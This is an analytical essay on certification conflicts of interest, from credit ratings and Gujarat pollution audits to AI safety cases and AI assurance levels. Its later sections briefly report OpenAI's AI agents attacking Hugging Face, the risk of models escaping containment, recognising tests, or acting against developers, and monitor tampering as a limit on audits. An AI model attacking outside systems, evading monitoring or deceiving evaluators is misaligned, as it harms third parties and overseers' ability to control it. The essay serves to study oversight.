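There seems to be little evidence that insurers trusted later certificates less. Aviation premiums rose sharply after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but insurers faced very large claims after years of low prices and would have had to charge more even if they trusted the FAA as much as before.

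Buyers may also keep asking for a certificate they no longer trust, because a rule requires it. Many governments require a Common Criteria certificate for the security products they buy. In 2024 Thomas Roche, a researcher at the French firm NinjaLab, described a flaw that let someone with physical access to certain security chips and suitable equipment extract their secret keys. The flaw went undetected for fourteen years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The manufacturer corrected its software, but agencies that needed a certified chip still had to buy one certified under the same system.

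## What happens when the certified party pays the certifier?

Most private certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify, and the company usually picks the certifier. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays, after the bond market, where the company that issues a bond pays for its credit rating. Such a certifier may see a product's flaws and still prefer to pass it. Before 1852, under a crude version of this arrangement, American steamboat owners could pay whichever inspector was most lenient.

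Payment cannot be the whole problem, though. Boiler owners paid the Hartford company that inspected their boilers, and manufacturers' fees became the main income of Underwriters Laboratories. Economic theory helps explain when a paid certifier stays honest and how much an honest one tells buyers.

### An honest certificate that says little

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) considers a monopoly certifier that decides how much of its findings to publish. In a fairly wide class of markets, the certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

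Suppose the values buyers place on products are spread evenly from £0 to £1,000, and inspection is free. The certifier gives every product the same mark, and buyers assume that anything without the mark is worthless. A marked product is worth £500 on average, so every seller will pay a fee just under £500. If the certifier instead published each product's exact value, its most profitable fee would be £250. Only sellers of the better half of products would pay it, so the certifier would earn an average of £125 per seller.

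The certifier in this example never lies, but a buyer learns almost nothing from its mark. Competition can help, since a rival can attract the better sellers with a more precise grade, and Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure. Vague marks do more damage when sellers can choose the product's quality. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that sellers then have no reason to make an effort unless certificates are informative.

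### When a bribe is worth refusing

A certifier that does publish grades can sell false ones. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works out when it would refuse. In his model, buyers learn a product's true quality after using it, and they never again trust a certifier that has lied. The certifier therefore compares one bribe now with all its future profits, and stays honest if

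B ≤ R × δ / (1 − δ)

Here B is what the largest bribe is worth to the certifier, R is the certifier's average profit per seller from honest work, and δ is the present value of a pound it will earn from the next seller.

If the certifier charges £300 to inspect the same products and each inspection costs it £100, uncertified products sell for £300. Certification then pays only for products worth at least £600, which is 40% of them. The certifier makes £200 on each of those, or £80 averaged over all sellers, so R is 80. The owner of a poor product could sell it for £1,000 with a false top grade instead of £300 without one, so would pay up to £700 for that grade. Strausz allows for bribes that are worth less to the certifier than they cost the seller, because sellers often pay them as favours, such as a consulting contract. If half the value is lost, B is 350.

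If δ is 0.9, the certifier refuses the bribe because its future profits are worth £80 × 9 = £720. It accepts if δ is 0.8, because those profits are then worth only £80 × 4 = £320.

Competition makes honesty harder. If three equal firms shared the £720 of future business, each would have only £240 to lose, so each would take the £350. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. This is a problem because a monopolist also has the most reason to publish little. In 2002, after the accountants Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's false accounts, an American law separated auditing from consulting. Strausz adds that this law might backfire by leaving auditors with less future income to protect. But the consulting contracts may themselves have been the bribe, so the law could have helped or hurt.

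The assumption that buyers always discover a false certificate is far too optimistic for a credence good. If they discovered only one in ten, the expected loss from taking the bribe would fall from £720 to £72. In this example, the certifier stays honest only if buyers discover at least about half of all false certificates. Stolper notes that a growing number of papers show certifiers routinely issuing inflated certificates.

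### Shopping for the best opinion

Ratings can also be inflated without bribes. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp suppose every rating agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, but the seller can collect several forecasts and publish the one it likes best. Consider an asset worth £100 and two agencies, each equally likely to guess too high or too low. If the asset is simple and the agencies err by £2, the higher of the two forecasts averages £101. If it is complex and they err by £20, the higher one averages £110. Buyers who knew how the seller picked the forecast could discount it, but many would take it at face value.

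Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the timing of the ratings inflation before the 2008 financial crisis to the growing complexity of securities built from thousands of home loans. The conflict of interest was older, because bond issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s.

The law made the damage worse by requiring buyers to use the ratings. From 1975, American regulators used ratings from officially recognised agencies to set how much capital brokers, and later banks, had to hold against an investment, and to decide which investments money-market funds could buy, so an investor who distrusted a triple-A rating might still need one. The official inquiry into the crisis found that agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's had given its top rating in 2006. In 2010 Congress told the regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules.

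### What changed when factories stopped hiring their auditors

The best evidence on issuer-pays certification comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, covering 473 factories, with those that would move to the new system chosen at random.

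Under the old system, a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and some auditors would supply a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors evidently did not take the measurements.

The researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks were also paid more than those whose readings did not. Near the end of that year, the engineers checked factories under both systems, with these results:

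| | Factory hires auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. These figures also provide a rare estimate of a certifier's false-pass rate. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, they passed about 65% of violations under the old system and about 14% under the new one. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for smoke particles, while the engineers found that 59% did.

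Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for large violations, so these plants had the most reason to cut pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

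Every factory in the new system got all the reforms at once, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered or whether central payment would work alone. Random assignment stopped factories from dismissing a strict auditor, the higher fee covered the cost of real measurements, and the repeat checks exposed invented ones. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues think that the parts depend on one another. For example, a factory can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings.

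The researchers also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. Pollution is unusually easy to audit, since a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later. But they cite a study of credit ratings with a similar finding. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors, and the gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Gujarat's regulator was persuaded and, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, has required random assignment since 2015.

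### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

In Gujarat, the law required certain factories to be audited. Where certification is voluntary, the sellers most eager to apply may be the ones buyers should avoid.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this effect among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the certifier that often made no checks. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, signed up with a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs they offered to look for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

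A well-known honest retailer gains little from a seal, while a site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses may gain a lot. If 5% of 900 honest sites and 30% of 100 dishonest ones apply, the certifier receives 45 honest applicants and 30 dishonest ones. A lenient certifier that passes 95% of the honest applicants and 80% of the dishonest ones will have a list on which 36% of sites are dishonest, although only 10% of all sites are. Its checks screen out some dishonest sites, but too few to offset their higher application rate. If it passed only 5% of the dishonest applicants, about 3% of its list would be dishonest.

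TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's conclusion, replying that about 12% of applicants never earned the seal and that every site that did had to change something first. TRUSTe's rules also concerned privacy policies more than spam and spyware, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Still, his result held when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and most visitors probably took the seal to mean more than that a site followed its own privacy policy.

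A rival seal, BBBOnLine, charged up to $7,000 a year, almost as much as TRUSTe, but made applicants pass more checks. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. The sample is too small to show they were better than average, but they did not have TRUSTe's problem. BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants, seemingly because few sites had joined.

### Breast implants filled with the wrong gel

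Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a CE mark to several hundred thousand women worldwide. For years it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its files. In 2012 a British expert group found that PIP implants ruptured two to six times as often as other implants, though it found no evidence that the industrial silicone was poisonous.

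In 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland assessed the company's quality system and design files and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's founder later admitted that staff hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or looked at the company's purchasing records. Patients' lawyers argued that those records would have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel. French government inspectors found the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported ruptures.

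A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to find out. The court also said that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can sue them. In June 2017 Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim.

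PIP deceived its certifier, so this is not a clear case of a certifier ignoring problems to keep a client. But the ruling shows how having the certified party pay can weaken a check without corruption. A notified body that made surprise visits and tested implants at its own expense would have cost more than its rivals and annoyed its clients, and the law did not require these checks. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay them.

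### The certificates behind Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread up the building through cladding panels with a plastic core. Contractors had fitted the panels during a recent refurbishment, over insulation that could also burn.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the makers of the tower's cladding panels and insulation had manipulated fire tests and misled the market, and that the bodies that certified these products had made this much easier. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier of building products, had certified the panels in 2008. Their manufacturer, Arconic, sold them in two forms and knew from a 2005 test that one burned far worse than the other, but did not tell the BBA. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, got its product through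 a large fire test by adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, and left the boards out of its description of the wall. LABC, which represents council building inspectors, then issued a certificate supporting the insulation's use on tall buildings.

The inquiry found that the certifiers were at fault as well as being victims of fraud. It said that the BBA had been incompetent and too ready to accommodate customers, and had failed to manage the conflict between attracting business and examining products rigorously. It found that LABC had not taken basic steps to ensure that its certificates were accurate. UKAS, the national accreditor, had relied too much on the candour of the bodies it assessed. The certificates were one of many failures. The architect and contractors also neglected to check whether the materials were suitable.

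To address the conflict of interest, the inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator take over testing and certification. Manufacturers would have to give it a product's full testing history, which would make it harder to publish a passed test and hide the failed ones. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but not to let it certify products, arguing that a body that both issued and policed certificates would have a new conflict of interest. Instead, it proposed supervising private certifiers more closely. It published a more detailed plan in December 2025, and in January 2026 it moved the existing Building Safety Regulator into a separate body as a step towards the new regulator.

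The government's concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable, since a regulator that issues certificates may be slow to admit that one was wrong. But the system that failed already included supervision, some of it by UKAS.

### Do reputation and liability keep certifiers honest?

Defenders of private certification reply that a certifier sells only trust, so it would be foolish to waste it, and that victims can sue a careless certifier. The case of Arthur Andersen supports the first argument, since its clients left after the Enron scandal and the firm collapsed, much as Strausz's model predicts. Strausz adds that documented cases of bribed certifiers are fairly rare, although for credence goods that could also mean that few cases come to light.

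Reputation works less well in the other cases because the certifier's customers are sellers. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor in Gujarat gained business from a reputation for leniency. Strictness wins a certifier business only if buyers refuse products with a discredited mark, and often they can't. Bond investors needed the rating, and implants needed a notified body's certificate. Website visitors could have ignored TRUSTe's seal, but most had probably never heard of Edelman's study, and companies kept paying for the seal.

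Andersen's collapse may also be hard to repeat. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Scholl, who compares proposed AI verifiers with credit-rating agencies, notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000.

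Liability has mostly come late and cost certifiers little. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled in 2014 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). It paid $200,000, about what 25 clients on its highest rate paid in a year. TRUSTe also told website users in its terms not to rely on the seal, which would have made it harder for them to sue. The largest rating agencies, S&P and Moody's, paid more, but not until 2015 (S&P, about $1.4 billion) and 2017 (Moody's, about $860 million), and both still dominate their market.

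TÜV Rheinland has faced the most serious claims. Germany's highest civil court accepted in 2020 that patients can in principle sue a notified body, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light. The threat of such claims may well make notified bodies more careful now. But a manager deciding in 2005 whether to pay for a surprise visit would have weighed a definite cost, and perhaps a lost client, against the risk of a lawsuit that no patient had yet won. Hartford's managers had a simpler calculation because the company lost money when a boiler burst, whether or not anyone could prove that its inspector had been careless.

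## What would an AI safety certificate certify?

Hartford's inspectors passed or failed a boiler after examining it. No single examination could show whether someone could use the hospital's AI system for something dangerous, so the maker has to argue for its claim in a safety case. An AI certifier would probably spend most of its time assessing that argument, and its certificate could mean anything from "the maker has written a safety case" to "the system is safe".

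### The parts of a safety case

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It used the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The wording comes from a British defence standard.

Everything in a safety case supports one top claim, which has to name the use and the setting. For example, the maker might claim that hospital staff can use version 3 to summarise adult patients' records, through the hospital's own login, without a serious increase in medical errors. "This system is safe" is too vague to defend. The maker then breaks the top claim into sub-claims that are narrow enough to support with evidence.

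One sub-claim might be that the summaries rarely omit an allergy, and the evidence might be a comparison of 5,000 summaries with the full records. The maker also has to explain why those records resemble the ones staff will use next year, because otherwise the comparison would do little to support the sub-claim. The maker then lists its assumptions, such as that a doctor checks the full record before prescribing, and its known doubts, such as that few of the test records came from patients with rare diseases.

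Unlike a pass mark, this structure lets a reader work out which claims a change would affect. If the hospital lets patients read the summaries at home, no doctor checks them first, so every sub-claim that relied on that check needs new support.

Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety was probably infeasible. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expected that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

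British high-hazard industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. A public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore installations submit safety cases to a regulator, and the law soon required them to do so. The operator had to explain why its platform was safe, and an official had to challenge the explanation, because the operator knew the platform better than a visiting official did.

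Researchers began to propose safety cases for advanced AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) welcome the interest but want AI researchers to rethink the foundations of their safety cases, using what older industries have learned.

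### One claim taken apart

Before anyone can test the claim that "this model gives a novice no material help towards a biological weapon", the developer has to define its terms. "This model" could mean the product on sale, with its safeguards, or the model without them. "No material help" implies a comparison with what the same novice could manage using a search engine and a library, and someone has to decide how much extra help counts as material.

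A developer can defend the claim by arguing that the model is not capable enough to help, or that safeguards stop it from helping. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses both arguments. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not yet help anyone develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. For known kinds, it acknowledged that the model had high levels of relevant knowledge, and relied on safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and noticeably weaker model, had less extensive protection.

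The table below breaks down the argument from safeguards. "Repeat" means a competent outsider could redo the work and compare the results. "Inspect" means the outsider could examine the developer's records, if the developer allowed it. "Trust" means accepting the developer's word.

| Part of the argument | Typical evidence | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every important way a novice might seek help | Analysis by specialists, some of it secret | Inspect, but nobody can prove that the list is complete |
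| The limit for "material help" is low enough | A judgement about acceptable risk | Inspect the reasoning, since no test can settle it |
| The bare model gives no more help than the developer estimates | Exam questions, and trials of novices with and without the model | Repeat, if the developer supplies the bare model |
| The safeguards withstand attack | Attempts by hired testers, and rewards for outsiders who find holes | Repeat, on the product itself |
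| The safeguards cover every route to the model | Settings and logs | Inspect on the day, trust afterwards |
| Nobody will steal the model and remove its safeguards | Security controls, mostly confidential | Trust, apart from what an auditor may inspect |
| The developer will find and close new holes | Its past response times | Inspect the past, trust the future |

Suppose a buyer is 95% confident of each of these seven parts, the parts are independent, and the claim fails if any of them fails. The buyer should then be about 70% confident of the claim. If an outsider repeats the two sets of tests and removes all doubt about them, this rises only to about 77%, so even excellent tests can leave most of the doubt in place. The calculation understates confidence where the parts back each other up. For example, a flaw in the safeguards matters less if the model without them has little relevant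 knowledge.

One of the parts that outsiders take mostly on trust has already failed. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, disclosed that for eleven months the company's classifiers had not run on conversations with the contractors who supply human feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, says Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The company also raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of weapon, though not above "low".

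An outside laboratory could have attacked the public product every day of those eleven months without finding the gap, because it was not in that product. The gap may have done no harm, since contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous strangers. Anthropic also disclosed it, which a company that cared only about appearances might not have done.

### Four things a certificate could attest

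A certifier that has received a safety case can make four different statements, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| What the certificate attests | What the certifier has to do | How it can be true of an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| A safety case exists | Ask for the document | The argument in it is wrong |
| The developer followed its own framework | Compare the developer's records with its published rules | The rules are too weak |
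| The argument and evidence are adequate | Read the case, challenge it and repeat some of the tests | The developer and the certifier overlooked the same danger |
| The system is safe enough | Do all of this and judge how much risk is acceptable | The certifier accepted too much risk, or a good argument led to a false conclusion |

Buyers learn almost nothing about a particular system from the fact that it has a safety case, because careless developers can write one too. Requiring every developer to write a safety case may still do some good, since writing one can reveal problems. That would make systems safer in general, but it would not help the hospital choose between them.

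A framework is a developer's own policy on which dangers to look for and what to do about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas of severe risk. A certifier can check compliance with such a policy fairly objectively, but the developer can change the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version to take effect since 24 February. In the May version, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules in August.

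Developers have good reasons to revise their rules as they learn more, and keeping an outdated rule could be worse than changing it. But a developer can relax a rule it is about to break and remain compliant. A certificate of compliance should therefore at least name the version of the rules it covers and list recent changes. Even when the rules are stable, a product can comply with them and still be unsafe, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

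To judge whether the argument and evidence are adequate, the certifier has to understand the subject and be willing to disagree. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for one section of Anthropic's February report. It published one review of the text it received and another of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic responded. The section covered only the risks of AI systems that automate research, one of four categories of risk, so even an entirely favourable review would not have applied to the other three.

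A certifier that declares a system safe enough must also decide how much risk other people should bear, and technical skill does not qualify it to do that. In its February report, Anthropic concluded that its activities so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test", partly because staying in business lets it do beneficial things. That conclusion may be right, but the people who would suffer from a mistake might weigh the benefits differently. It seems more appropriate for a legislature or regulator to set the limit on risk than for the developer or a firm it hires.

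The report also distinguishes between the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already impose and the risk there would be if the whole industry behaved as Anthropic does. A low figure for added risk could be accurate even if every system on the market were dangerous. In this way it resembles FDA clearance, which compares a new device with an older one.

To a hospital purchasing manager who has never heard of a safety case, a badge that reads "Safety case certified" sounds much like "certified safe". The manager has no reason to suspect that the certifier may only have confirmed that a document exists. This is the same kind of false signal as an "FDA registration certificate", but it is harder to spot because the badge includes the word "safety".

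Sellers gain when buyers mistake a limited check for a full assessment. Suppose confirming that a safety case exists costs £5,000, having experts assess it costs £2 million, and buyers treat both certificates the same. Most developers would buy the cheaper one, and a developer that paid for the full assessment would get nothing extra. Assurance levels like those of the Common Criteria are one way to show buyers the difference. The certifier could also state on the certificate what it did not assess, though the French disclaimer on patents suggests that an abbreviation would not be enough.

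### What developers write now

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The proposal came two months after a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but calls this an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each more capable generation of models behaves in new and complex ways.

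Under the guidelines, developers should train models in ways that do not reward misbehaviour, contain them during training, and monitor what they do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds that developers should check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

The internal checks are more unusual. According to the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors should have enough access to verify the argument. The company should also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if someone later finds a flaw that could undermine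 the argument.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the guidelines a good list that would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full. But he doubted that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried about the habit of listing risks. A developer can address every risk on its list and still miss one that nobody thought of.

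The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. A safety case for a training run might show that a model is unlikely to escape from OpenAI's computers, but the hospital needs a safety case that covers what strangers could do with the product.

By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders can use it. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI may have made real progress in the seven weeks after it called safety cases an aspiration, but someone who read only the later document could easily think it already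 had safety cases like those in aviation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it said would complement its safety cases.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a written safety case, although they assess the company's activities as a whole rather than one product in one setting. They grew out of a trial, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), which Anthropic published with one review by its own staff and one by METR. For each danger, the February 2026 report describes how harm could occur, what the models can do, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. For example, Anthropic bases its argument about the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes on experience with earlier models, tests of the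 model's behaviour, and reasons to think that the model could not have defeated those tests.

The report includes much of what an assessor would want, such as the limits of its evidence. But Anthropic chose the categories, wrote the argument and assigned the ratings. It also redacted one appendix, which may be sensible for a document about weapons and security, but the public can't check that part either. Since April 2026, the company's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, to request outside reviews. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

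The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and has continued to work on how to build safety cases. Its researchers helped write an example that year for safeguards against misuse, in which testers measure how much effort it takes to get past a system's safeguards. The developer uses the result to estimate how many people would succeed in misusing the system, and updates the estimate after release as new attacks appear. An outsider could disagree with one of the numbers and work out how much it matters, which is harder with a rating such as "very low". But the estimate still depends on guesses about how many people would try to misuse the system.

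### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A completed safety case can provide little assurance that an aircraft is safe, as Britain's armed forces learned on 2 September 2006. Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had met a very hot surface in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection.

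The Nimrod had a safety case, completed in 2005. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* recounts that BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Rules introduced in 2002 required a safety case so that engineers would find catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident.

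Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, published his review of the Nimrod disaster in October 2009. He called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

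BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards it identified open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ's staff could have discovered this from the company's reports, but Haddon-Cave found that they had not read those reports. QinetiQ signed off the work anyway. Its client was the ministry, so BAE Systems, the manufacturer, was not paying its own assessor. But the ministry's team had helped write the safety case and wanted it finished.

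In 2005, the Nimrod had a safety case, and an independent adviser had supported it. Neither fact was good evidence that its argument for safety was adequate. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and understandable to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the name would not presuppose that the aircraft was safe. In *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

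### Does arguing for safety make people overconfident?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. An engineer who must show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. She would rather engineers tried to show how the system could cause harm. The Nimrod fits her argument because its engineers took thirty years of flying as proof of safety and gave too little weight to warnings such as a ruptured hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004.

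Defenders of safety cases reply that the alternatives can hide bad reasoning. An engineer using a checklist could confirm that someone had assessed the Nimrod's fire risk without explaining why that risk was acceptable. In a safety case, the engineer has to give the reason, so a critic can find the weak step. METR could propose changes to Anthropic's argument because Anthropic had written it down.

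This reply is right about what a safety case makes possible, but somebody still has to read the safety case critically. BAE Systems had recorded the open hazards, and the independent adviser did not look at them. It is hard to say whether checklists would do better on average, because there seems to be no experiment on safety cases like the one on auditors in Gujarat. Better equipment, or the fright the disaster gave the industry, could also explain why offshore accidents became rarer after Piper Alpha.

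OpenAI's requirement for a written dissent is a sensible answer to Leveson because it makes someone responsible for showing that the case is wrong. A colleague also knows more about the system than most outsiders could learn in a few weeks. But the dissenter works for the same company, under the same pressure to release the next model. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes the departure of David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. In October 2026 he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, arguing that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. Robinson is only one former employee, but he was well placed to see how the reports were produced.

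Frontier models also change much faster than the Nimrod did. The Nimrod's engineers had thirty years of flight history to draw on, even though they misread it. A developer that releases a new model every few months has little experience with any of them, and it will be tempted to reuse most of the previous safety case, including assumptions that no longer hold. A certifier can guard against this by asking what has changed and testing those parts first. It can also publish its objections and the developer's answers, so that buyers have some evidence that it read the case.

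## Can outsiders verify an AI developer's safety claims today?

Outsiders can check some of an AI developer's claims, such as the result of a particular test, if the developer lets them see enough. They can't yet confirm the claim that matters most to the hospital, that nobody can use the system for dangerous purposes. How close they can come to confirming it depends largely on what the developer shows them and how long they have to examine it.

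### What assessors do

An assessor can start by repeating the developer's own test, which requires the original prompts and scoring rules and almost exactly the same version of the model. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that repeating a test often reveals mistakes in how the developer ran it, or shows that slightly rewording a question changes the result. Even a successful repeat does not show that the test was a good one, and an exact repeat may be impossible because the developer may keep some techniques secret and a model can answer the same question differently each time.

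Assessors can reduce that weakness by running a different test, using a method they choose or attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. Anyone can test the public product this way, but assessors need the developer to switch off the safeguards to find out what the model could do without them.

Assessors can also review documents. Suppose the developer reports that its model did badly on an exam about pathogens. A biologist who reads the questions may notice that they cover general microbiology and not the practical steps at which a novice would get stuck. For this, the biologist needs the questions, the scoring rules and the reasons for choosing them. The biologist would not notice an error in the software that ran the exam. Reviewing a whole safety case requires more material, including the test results and the limits the developer set, and enough time to ask follow-up questions.

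Interviews can show where practice differs from the documents. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees "help you find your blind spots" in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report on Boise State Public Radio's site. An assessor needs to meet people whom management did not pick and who feel free to talk. But even frank employees can describe only the problems they know about. Anthropic had not noticed that its classifiers were off for its contractors, so an assessor would probably have needed the company's logs to find that gap.

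### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an assessment can support. As in the Common Criteria, the level applies to the assessment, not the product, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
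| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Practice differs from the documents; the company has systems it did not mention |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings, training and test logs, full safety cases, staff in several departments | Problems in places the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
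| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as interference with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several separate audit teams | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

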